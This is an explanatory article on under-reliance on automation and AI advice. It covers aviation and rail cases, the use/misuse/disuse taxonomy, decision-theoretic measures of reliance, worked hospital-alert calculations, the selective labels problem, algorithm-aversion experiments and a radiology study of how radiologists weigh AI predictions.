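# Under-reliance on AI: when ignoring reliable automation causes harm

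## What is under-reliance, and when is refusing automated advice a mistake?

Under-reliance on automation means rejecting or ignoring automated advice that is correct, or that is better on average than the person's own judgment. People do this with cockpit warnings, medical alerts, statistical forecasts and recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the harm often falls on someone other than the person who refused the advice. In 2012, for example, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight near Jakarta, Indonesia, drifted out of a holding turn and hit a mountain, killing all 45 people on board. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, Indonesian investigators found that the terrain-warning system began to call "terrain ahead, pull up" about 38 seconds before impact, and that the captain switched it off, assuming a fault in its database. Their analysis suggested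 that the aircraft might have avoided the mountain if the crew had reacted within 24 seconds of the first warning.

That refusal was clearly wrong. Most refusals are harder to judge, because automated advice is sometimes wrong and the person sometimes has information the system doesn't have.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The usual terms come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and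 disuse. If nurses ignore an alert that fires for every second patient, the first mistake was arguably the hospital's decision to install it.

Disuse here means a standing practice, such as leaving a system off or routinely ignoring it. Under-reliance is broader and also covers a single refusal. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, defines disuse more precisely as failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would maximise gains or minimise losses. By that definition, refusing advice, even correct advice, is not disuse if refusing had the better expected outcome at the time.

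Refusal can also mean that an organisation never adopts a system. After the 1987 rail collision at Chase, Maryland, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a freight engineer, impaired by marijuana, had failed to stop at a signal. Its finding of probable cause also named the railroad regulator and Amtrak, for failing to require automatic safety backup devices on every train in the corridor, and Conrail, which ran the freight train, for failing to use them. Among the contributing factors, the Board listed the muting of a warning whistle in the lead locomotive, which is closer to what the Superjet captain did.

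Some people leave a system running but click past its messages unread. Others read the advice, consider the case and decide differently, which is called an override. Overrides are the easiest to justify, because only someone who has looked at both the case and the advice can add new information to the decision. Records often don't distinguish ignoring advice from overriding it. A log entry showing that a doctor did not follow an alert looks the same whether the doctor considered the alert or never saw it.

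### Trust and reliance

People's use of a system does not always match their opinion of it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treated trust as an attitude: a person expects someone or something to help them reach their goals, although the outcome is uncertain and they could be let down. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because engaging it would take too long or require more effort than it saves.

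Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. They reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of reliance, and argue that trust ratings are not enough to tell whether people accept the right advice and reject the wrong advice. A survey in which staff express distrust of a tool is therefore weak evidence that they under-rely on it.

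Lee and See proposed matching trust to what the system can do, which they called calibration. Trust that exceeds the system's capability (overtrust) leads to misuse, while trust that falls short of it (distrust) leads to disuse. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

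Trust needs more than calibration on average, and Lee and See added two properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better performance from worse. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular moment. For example, a radiologist might place moderate trust in a program that reads adult scans very well and children's scans badly. That trust may match the program's average performance exactly, but the radiologist will still rely on the program too little for adults and too much for children.

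### The four outcomes of a disagreement

Experimenters often test whether advice changes people's minds by asking them to decide first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the possible outcomes when the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
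| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first decision | Incorrect self-reliance |

The bottom row shows the simplest form of under-reliance. Researchers calculate several scores from these four counts. When the person and the system agree from the start, researchers can't tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the system, because the person would have given that answer anyway.

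In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, people missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to correct them, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These percentages are shares of different totals, so comparing them does not show which error happened more often.

People's reliance on automated advice may depend on whether they see it before or after making their own judgment. Dzindolet and colleagues described experiments in which students viewed about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When students saw an automated detector's answer first, they erred with a probability of 0.27 on slides where the detector was wrong and 0.13 where it was right, which points to misuse, or relying on the detector too much, as the larger problem. In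 other studies, students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the detector's, and 81% of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate still chose their own. Order may not explain the whole difference, because the first studies measured answers to single slides and the others measured a choice between two track records. The coupon choice resembles later experiments on algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs at least as well.

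### Why one bad outcome does not settle the matter

The four-way table classifies a refusal by how the case turned out, which is useful for counting errors but a poor standard for judging conduct. Someone who rejects advice that had a 90% chance of being wrong still goes in the bottom row with the Superjet captain if the advice turns out to be right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, showed that the table can misidentify the problem. They noticed studies in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance, while the error counts indicated over-reliance. Suppose a person and a system disagree 100 times, the system is right in 80 of those cases, and nothing on the screen indicates which 80. The best policy is to follow the system every time, which produces 20 errors. A person who follows it 90%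 of the time, at random, accepts 18 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 correct ones. Most of these 26 errors come from over-reliance, yet the person would make fewer errors by following the system more.

Their alternative starts from cases where the person and the system disagree. The level of reliance is the probability that the person takes the system's recommendation in those cases. They compare this with the level a rational decision-maker would choose, given the same information, to maximize the expected payoff. A person below that level under-relies, and the mistake is more serious when more payoff is lost. If neither the person nor the system has any information about the answer, every level of reliance does equally badly, so refusing the advice does no harm.

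Refusing automated advice is a mistake if the system is right more often than the person in disagreements of that kind, after allowing for the harm each type of error does and any information only the person has. When there are only two possible answers, if the system has a better overall record than the person, it is also right in more of their disagreements, because cases where they agree add equally to both records. A person who overrides a more accurate system in the right cases can still do better than the system alone.

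People in one recent experiment were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to reject. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was correct in 75% of trials. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials (20.8% where the advice was correct and 9.7% where it was wrong). About 32% of their overrides therefore rejected wrong advice, compared with the 25% expected from overriding at random. Participants accepted good advice or rejected bad advice in about 64% of trials, but they would have been right in 75% if they had accepted all of it.

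A delayed diagnosis after a radiologist and an AI disagree does not by itself show that the radiologist was wrong to refuse the AI's advice. LungIMPACT, a trial at five English hospitals, used AI to move abnormal chest X-rays up the queue for a radiologist. According to *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's summary of the results, 53 patients with lung cancer had an X-ray that the AI flagged as abnormal but in which the radiologist's report identified no abnormality. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, against 38 days when both had judged the X-ray abnormal. The AI and the radiologists differed on 30% of 93,326 X-rays, or about 28,000. The 53 cases were selected because cancer came to light later, so they do not show how often the AI was right when it alone flagged an X-ray. Cancers that a radiologist overlooks may also be harder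 to see, which would itself lengthen the wait. And because the trial used the flags to order the queue, a radiologist whose report differed from the AI was not necessarily refusing its advice.

### A worked example

Suppose an alert for a dangerous infection catches 80% of the patients who have it and fires for 10% of those who do not. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, depends on how common the infection is.

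Suppose an alert fires for 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones. In a hospital where 200 of 10,000 patients are infected, it produces 160 true alerts and 980 false ones, so 14% of its alerts are true. In a hospital where 2,000 of 10,000 are infected, the same alert produces 1,600 true alerts and 800 false ones, so 67% are true. Staff in the first hospital see about six false alarms for every real one, and may reasonably feel that the alert is useless. Parasuraman and Riley thought disuse often arises this way, because designers balance false alarms against missed cases without considering how rare the condition is.

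Whether the staff should respond is a separate matter, and it turns on costs. Say that missing an infection does 20 times as much harm as a needless check, and that a check reliably finds the infection. If *p* is the probability that the patient is infected, ignoring the alert has an expected cost of 20 × *p*, and checking has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − *p*). Checking is cheaper when

20*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/21, or about 4.8%.

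The alert is right 14% of the time, well above that threshold. Ignoring all 1,140 alerts would cause 160 × 20 = 3,200 units of harm, while checking them all would cause 980. Every alert is therefore worth checking, even though six out of seven are wrong.

At the hospital with the higher infection rate, the alert misses 400 infected patients among the 7,600 for whom it does not fire. That is 5.3%, still above the threshold, so the staff should check everybody. The alert is usually correct when it fires, but it doesn't change any decision.

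The 20-to-1 ratio is a judgment about harm, and people can disagree about it. At 5 to 1, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%, and ignoring the 14% alert becomes correct. Two doctors may therefore respond differently to the same alert even if they agree on its accuracy.

Information that the doctor has and the alert lacks changes the calculation in the same way. Suppose that each of the 1,140 patients with an alert in the first hospital has just had a laboratory test that finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. The test is positive for 144 patients. Of the remaining 996, only 16 are infected, or 1.6%, well below the threshold. A doctor who overrides the alert for those 996 patients is right to do so every time, including the 16 times when the patient turns out to be infected. An investigator who looked only at those 16 cases would find that the alert was correct, the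 doctor dismissed it and the patient came to harm.

### When attention runs short

The calculation so far leaves out the interruption each alert causes. If handling an alert, true or false, adds a loss of *c* units, the threshold becomes (1 + *c*)/21. If *c* is 1, the same loss as a needless check, the threshold is 9.5%, and the alert's 14.0% still exceeds it. If *c* is 2, the threshold rises to 14.3%, just above 14.0%, and ignoring the alert becomes the better policy.

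Alerts also draw on the same limited staff time, so a set of alerts can do harm even when each one passes the test individually. Suppose the staff have time for 1,140 checks and the hospital adds a second alert, for a different infection that is equally dangerous. It also fires 1,140 times, and 5% of its alerts are true. Judged alone, and ignoring the attention it takes up, it clears the 4.8% threshold. If the staff cannot tell which alerts are more urgent and respond to half of each kind, they find 80 cases from the first alert and about 28 from the second, for a total of about 108, compared with 160 before the hospital added the second alert.

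After many false or unhelpful alerts, people respond less to all alerts, a decline that clinicians call alert fatigue. This is partly a sensible response to a low positive predictive value and partly under-reliance, because the habit carries over to alerts that warrant a response. The share of alerts that staff ignore is not enough to separate the two. That also requires knowing how many of the ignored alerts were true, and often nobody does.

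### Outcomes that nobody sees

This gap in knowledge is called the selective labels problem. In machine learning, a label is the true answer for a case, and in many settings people learn it only if they make a particular choice. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives two standard examples. A court learns whether a defendant will return without committing another offence only if a judge grants release, and an employer learns how well a candidate performs only after hiring them.

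When a judge overrides an algorithm by releasing someone, the decision can be checked against what that person does next, but when the judge overrides it by detaining someone, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out a similar problem in medicine, where only patients who had the test have a final diagnosis. A doctor who ignores an alert and orders no test therefore loses the most direct evidence of whether ignoring it was a mistake.

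In the worked example, a hospital that ignored all 1,140 alerts would leave 160 infections unexamined. If a quarter of those infections later became serious enough to enter the records, an audit would find 40 infections among 1,140 alerts, or 3.5%. Because that is below the 4.8% threshold, ignoring the alerts would look like the right policy, even though it had caused 3,200 units of harm.

The same gap distorts the algorithm's estimates. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such records estimates how likely an outcome is among people with given characteristics for whom a human made the decision that let the outcome be seen, rather than among everyone with those characteristics. If judges release only the defendants who impress them in court, the released defendants may be safer than detained ones with identical files.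 A model trained on the released group would then understate the danger of the rest, and a judge who overrode it might be right for reasons that aren't in the file.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem of a decision-maker who sees more than the algorithm. For some ways of scoring errors, the data still narrow the answer to a range. Getting a single answer requires stronger assumptions, namely that the choice is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that every kind of person had some chance of being chosen. The first assumption rules out useful private knowledge, which is the main defence of an override, so using it to prove that overrides are mistaken assumes much of the conclusion.

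The 2018 paper instead trains a model on the experts' judgments in cases where they are very confident. This may produce a better model, but it cannot show that confident experts are wrong, because it treats their confidence as evidence that they are right.

Decisions can also change the outcomes used to judge automated advice. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) makes this point about algorithms used in settings such as child welfare, where some outcomes appear only for families that officials choose to investigate. Suppose an alert predicts that a patient will deteriorate, a nurse acts on it and the patient recovers. The record shows an alert followed by no deterioration, and a careless evaluator would count the alert as false.

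Some fields mostly avoid this problem. In sales forecasting, for example, if the choice of forecast has little effect on sales, researchers can compare both the manager's forecasts and the model's with actual sales. In other fields, a partial remedy is to have other experts review the cases where the person and the model disagreed. In LungIMPACT, specialist radiologists and radiographers carried out 28,000 such reviews. These reviews can include patients who never had a follow-up scan, but they provide another reading of the X-ray rather than a diagnosis.

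## Why do people reject advice that is better than their own judgment?

One well-tested reason is that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing each make mistakes. People also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to disliking machines, such as overrating their own skill, tiring of false alarms, or worrying about how others will judge them.

The research goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical rules predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than human forecasters did. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) also cites a later analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. "Algorithm" here means any evidence-based formula, such as a weighted sum of test scores.

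Daniel Kahneman recalled that clinical psychologists met Meehl's ideas "with hostility and disbelief". Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who quote this remark in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that such stories circulated for decades before anyone tested experimentally whether people distrust algorithms. The experiments that followed gave conflicting results.

### Seeing a model make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with about 2,400 participants. In three, participants acted as university admissions officers and forecast how real business students had performed relative to their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, participants ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

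In four of the experiments, participants chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was somebody else. Before choosing, one group saw no forecasts, another made practice forecasts and learned the true answers, a third saw the model's forecasts with the true answers, and a fourth did both.

Two re-analyses of the published data give exact counts. Collins's *An example data analysis* covers the first student experiment, and *Reproducing the original findings* covers the larger airline experiment. In both experiments, the alternative to the model was the participant's own forecasts.

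| Forecasts seen before choosing | Chose the model (students) | Chose the model (airlines) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

When people saw the model's forecasts, the share who chose it fell by about 40 percentage points in the student experiment and 15 in the airline one. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people less willing to use their own forecasts.

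The choice cost them money. In the student experiment, the model's paid forecasts were off by an average of 22.1 percentiles, and the participants' by 26.6. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for their own. In the larger airline experiment, people's errors were almost twice the model's (8.3 ranks against 4.3), and the average bonus was 30 cents instead of 49.

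Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had watched the model beat the human. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment.

Seeing a model err can make people's view of its accuracy more realistic and still leave them unwilling to use it. In the student experiment, the bonuses imply that the model came within five percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time, and participants about 14%. People who had seen no forecasts guessed 47% for the model and 37% for themselves, while those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own guessed 37% and 32%. On average, the second group still rated the model as the better forecaster, yet only 23% of them chose it. They answered these questions after choosing, so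 the answers may partly reflect the choice. But Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

High expectations may explain why people lose so much trust in a machine when it makes errors. Dzindolet and colleagues told some students that an imperfect automated detector would help them find camouflaged soldiers in 200 slides, and told others that they would see a previous participant's answers. The first group predicted 14 errors from the detector, and the second predicted 46 from the person. Someone who expects 14 errors from a machine will be disappointed by 30, even if a person would have made more. This may help explain why, in the coupon experiments by the same researchers, most students who learned that the detector was far more accurate still chose to rely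 on their own judgment.

People may also interpret the same error differently depending on whether a person or an algorithm made it. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, and that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggested that if people think of an algorithm as a fixed rule, they will take an error as proof that the rule is bad, whereas they will think a human who makes an error can still improve. But people barely improved with practice in these experiments. In one of the student experiments, all the participants practised with feedback, and their average error was 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 afterwards, compared with about 22.6 both times for the model.

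Lombrozo also questioned the word "aversion", since a person can prefer Thai food to Indian food without being averse to Indian food. Participants may have wrongly believed that their background knowledge of universities and careers gave them an advantage over the model.

### Experiments that found the opposite

Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, saw advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured the "weight on advice" by dividing how far a person moved by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, is told 160 and settles on 155 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

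Logg and colleagues gave participants the same numerical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. When participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, they moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way towards advice labelled as an algorithm's, compared with 30% for advice labelled as other people's. The figures were 37% and 21% for forecasts of song rankings, and 38% and 26% for predictions of whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

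Differences in study design explain much of the apparent conflict. Logg and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate the algorithm had been. When the team reused the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues without showing any past performance, 66% of people chose the algorithm's estimate over their own. That is close to the 65% who chose the model in the first row of the table for the student experiment, and somewhat above the 54% for the airline experiment. People who haven't seen an algorithm fail are often willing to use it.

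People are also more willing to use an algorithm when it replaces someone else's judgment than when it replaces their own. In the same airline task, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, but participants were more confident in their own estimates than in a stranger's. Dietvorst and colleagues had also found that people were more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own opinion, which also leads people to discount advice from humans.

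The two teams also measured different things. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 45% is giving it more weight than people usually give to advice from other people, but is still giving more than half the weight to their own first answer. If forced to choose between the two answers, that person might well choose their own.

People can prefer algorithmic advice and still under-rely on it. Logg and colleagues told participants that advice came either from one random person or from an algorithm that had averaged 314 people's estimates. Participants should have given the random person's guess about half the weight, since neither guess was likely to be better, and the algorithm's average nearly all of it. They gave the person 24% and the algorithm 34%, so they underweighted the person's advice by about 26 percentage points and the algorithm's by about 66.

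Expertise made people less receptive to advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same tasks to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals heavily discounted advice whether it was said to come from an algorithm or from other people, and when it was attributed to an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. That accuracy result is based on only three forecasts, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. But the pattern matches a 1986 study, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a decision rule and performed worse.

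### What the larger reviews found

Two meta-analyses published in 2025 pooled hundreds of these results. Both report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means people responded less favourably to AI than to humans. If responses follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.21 puts the average response to AI at about the 42nd percentile of responses to humans.

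Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants and found that people preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives forecasting a product's sales as a case where people prefer AI. Under-reliance is most likely in cases such as diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films, where AI does at least as well as humans but people are reluctant to rely on it because they want personal treatment.

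The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports an analysis that excludes eight outliers. In it, people preferred humans by similar margins when the AI seemed less capable (*d* = −0.47), when the task seemed personal (−0.43) and when both were true (−0.36). People can therefore prefer a human for a task that seems personal even when the AI seems more capable. Results varied widely, and even under the conditions most favourable to AI, the analysis predicts that 80% of comparable studies would find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, which includes a slight preference for humans.

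Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reviewed experiments on consumers in *Not all AI is created equal*, covering 440 effect sizes and 76,142 participants. The average effect was −0.21, with negative values indicating resistance to AI. Resistance was strongest for robots and other embodied AI, and it was stronger in domains such as transport and public safety than in business and management. Resistance weakened over the two decades covered, and judgments of AI's competence were close to neutral in the most recent years. Effects also shrank as experiments became more realistic, so some laboratory studies probably exaggerate how much people resist AI in practice.

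Qin and colleagues' review found that preference for AI was stronger for robots than for software, but Zehnle and colleagues' review found the reverse. Neither result justifies a general claim that giving AI a body makes people trust it more or less.

These averages mix attitudes with behaviour. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, so surveys may overstate how readily people will act on AI advice. Zehnle and colleagues pooled consumer responses that included judgments of competence, so their average isn't the rate at which people reject advice. A preference for humans counts as under-reliance only where the AI is better, and neither average shows whether it is.

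Some recent studies find no general preference for humans or algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for the ones written by humans. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about equally. Information about the algorithm made many of them more favorable to it, but many others did not change their preference.

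### Advice from language models

The articles Qin and colleagues pooled all date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot built on a large language model. A more recent experiment suggests that people treat advice from these models much as they treat other advice, by shifting their own judgment part of the way towards it.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, a riskier one from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o, and could revise their own. Both were leading models when the experiment took place in spring 2024. Participants knew only that an AI system had made the recommendation.

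After seeing the advice, 81% changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway. Because each person's recommendation was chosen at random, Choi and colleagues could also compare the two groups directly. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. Logg and colleagues put the usual movement towards human advice at 30% to 35%, although the tasks and measures differ too much for a close comparison.

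This partial response may have been reasonable, because no single portfolio was right for everyone. The recommendations changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. Some participants wrongly believed that their first portfolio was better than the AI's. They revised as much as the others, but less of the change was toward the advice. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs only after the decision, so the decision may have caused the beliefs. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

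### False alarms, self-confidence, workload and blame

Antoniou distinguishes between rejecting an algorithm because you believe it is less capable and rejecting it because you find it unpleasant to use. Only the second reason is a dislike of algorithms. Someone who rejects good advice because they believe the algorithm is less capable has made a factual mistake, which better information might correct.

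False alarms can lead people to ignore later alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Dzindolet and colleagues cite work from 1995 in which telling people how trustworthy an alarm was reduced this effect. That suggests people ignore alarms partly because they underestimate how trustworthy the alarms are, not only because they find them annoying.

Even people who know exactly how often an alarm is right can respond to it badly. In the earlier hospital example, 14% of 1,140 alerts were true, and a missed infection did 20 times as much harm as a needless check. If the staff matched their response to the alert's accuracy by checking a random 14% of the alerts, they would find about 22 of the 160 infections and cause about 2,890 units of harm. That is nearly as much as ignoring every alert (3,200) and almost three times as much as checking them all (980).

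People don't always stop using automation after a failure. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice plant and could operate each of three subsystems by hand or automatically. One subsystem failed from time to time. Participants rarely switched a subsystem between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure. But the failures happened under both kinds of control, so participants had little reason to expect the other method to work better.

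People deciding whether to rely on a machine compare it with their own ability, which they often overrate. In one experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, 23% of participants explained their choice by saying that they trusted the automated aid less than themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues varied how accurate a forecast had to be to earn money. Accepting forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, instead of within 5, made the task easier for both the person and the model. Participants became more confident in themselves but not in the model, and fewer of them chose it, although it would still have earned them more.

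Some people want to remain in charge even when it gains them nothing. When students learned that the aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71% said they chose their own answers because relying on the aid would not earn them more. That doesn't explain why they preferred their own answers to the aid's, and Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that the choice gave them a feeling of control. The same motive may explain why, in later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Other students felt that they ought to earn their reward through their own work. This feeling is evidently not specific to machines, since only 17% of students with an automated aid reported it, compared with 44% of those paired with another person.

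A taste for risk could also lead people to reject better advice. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggests that people accept a greater chance of very bad forecasts from humans in exchange for a greater chance of very good ones. This can't fully explain the 2015 results, because participants in the larger airline experiment thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, and seeing it err still made many of them reluctant to use it.

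A heavy workload can make people rely on automation more or less. Dzindolet and colleagues expect busy or tired people to rely on it more, and they cite experiments in which people over-relied on an automated monitor only when they also had two other tasks to do by hand. But switching a system on also takes effort, so a busy person who is already doing the job manually may leave a useful system off. Whether the system is on by default could therefore affect its use more than the operator's opinion of it.

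High stakes may also make people prefer their own judgment. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that severe penalties for failure lead people to put more effort into the task themselves, and they mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers described turning off automated systems. They did not test this, and elsewhere in the same report they predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in their experiments.

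Professionals also worry about what other people will think of them. Dietvorst and colleagues cite 2013 research on patients' opinions of doctors who used diagnostic software, which showed that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A doctor who expects that reaction has a reason not to use the software even when she believes it is more accurate than she is. Avoiding it may protect her reputation but leave the patient with a worse diagnosis.

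## How do experts combine an AI prediction with what they already know?

In one large experiment, radiologists adjusted their assessments towards an AI's predictions but gave the predictions too little weight. They also did not account for the fact that they and the AI were reading the same X-ray. Their accuracy did not improve on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. Measures such as weight on advice show how much people adjust. To judge whether they adjusted by the right amount, researchers also need to know how much the advice adds to the information the person already has.

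### The radiology experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or nothing else. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which gave a probability for each finding on a list. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

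Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients' cases once each, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read 60 cases in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so that the team could compare the same person's judgment of the same patient with and without AI. Another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where tests do exist, results are available only for the patients doctors chose to test (the selective labels problem). The team therefore asked five specialist chest radiologists to assess every patient, and counted a finding as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

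When the AI compared a patient who had a finding with one who didn't, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. It outperformed 78% of the radiologists on this measure. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's unaided judgment scored 88%, so the radiologists' judgments contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

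Without AI or clinical history, the radiologists' probabilities were on average 22.6 percentage points away from the panel's verdict, which was scored as 0% or 100%. Clinical history reduced this error by 0.9 points. AI predictions increased it by 0.3 points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Seeing the AI's predictions closed about 18% of the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's, so they had not ignored it. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

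The average effect was near zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's when the predicted probability of a finding was below 20%, but moved them further away when it was in the middle of the range. AI help also improved the judgments of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent. The AI rarely gave probabilities above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about confident positive predictions.

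Neither distrust nor lack of effort is an obvious explanation. The radiologists studied figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example cases before starting, and only 16% said in the final survey that they thought the AI was inaccurate. As evidence of effort, they agreed with the panel about as often as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for the hospital.

### A model of the weights

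Someone who combines evidence correctly should not do worse, on average, for having more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore modelled how the radiologists departed from correct updating. The model uses odds, meaning the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of an AI signal is its likelihood ratio (LR): a signal with a ratio of 6 is six times as common among patients with the finding as among patients without it. Under Bayes' rule, the radiologist should multiply the odds by that ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, in which each source can have its own weight:

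log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b* × log LR + *d* × log [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

Here *q* is the probability based on the radiologist's own information, and *p* is the probability she reports after seeing the AI's prediction. The weight on the AI's signal is *b*, and the weight on her own information is *d*. Updating is correct when *b* = *d* = 1 and the likelihood ratio counts only what the signal adds to her own information. Automation neglect means *b* is less than *d*, and automation bias means *b* is greater than *d*. This definition of automation bias is narrower than the one in which a person follows a machine instead of checking for themselves.

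Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, and the AI gives a signal with a likelihood ratio of 6. Correct updating raises her odds from 3/7 to 18/7, a probability of 72%. If *b* = 0.3 and *d* = 1, the signal multiplies her odds by only about 1.7, and she ends at 42%. If she treats only patients above 50%, she won't treat this patient, although she would have if she had updated correctly.

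Now suppose the AI's signal largely reflects a cloudy patch that she has already taken into account. Among patients who look like this one to her, the signal is only twice as common in those with pneumonia as in those without. The correct probability is then 46%, and she should not treat. If she gives the signal full weight as independent evidence, she overestimates the probability at 72% and treats.

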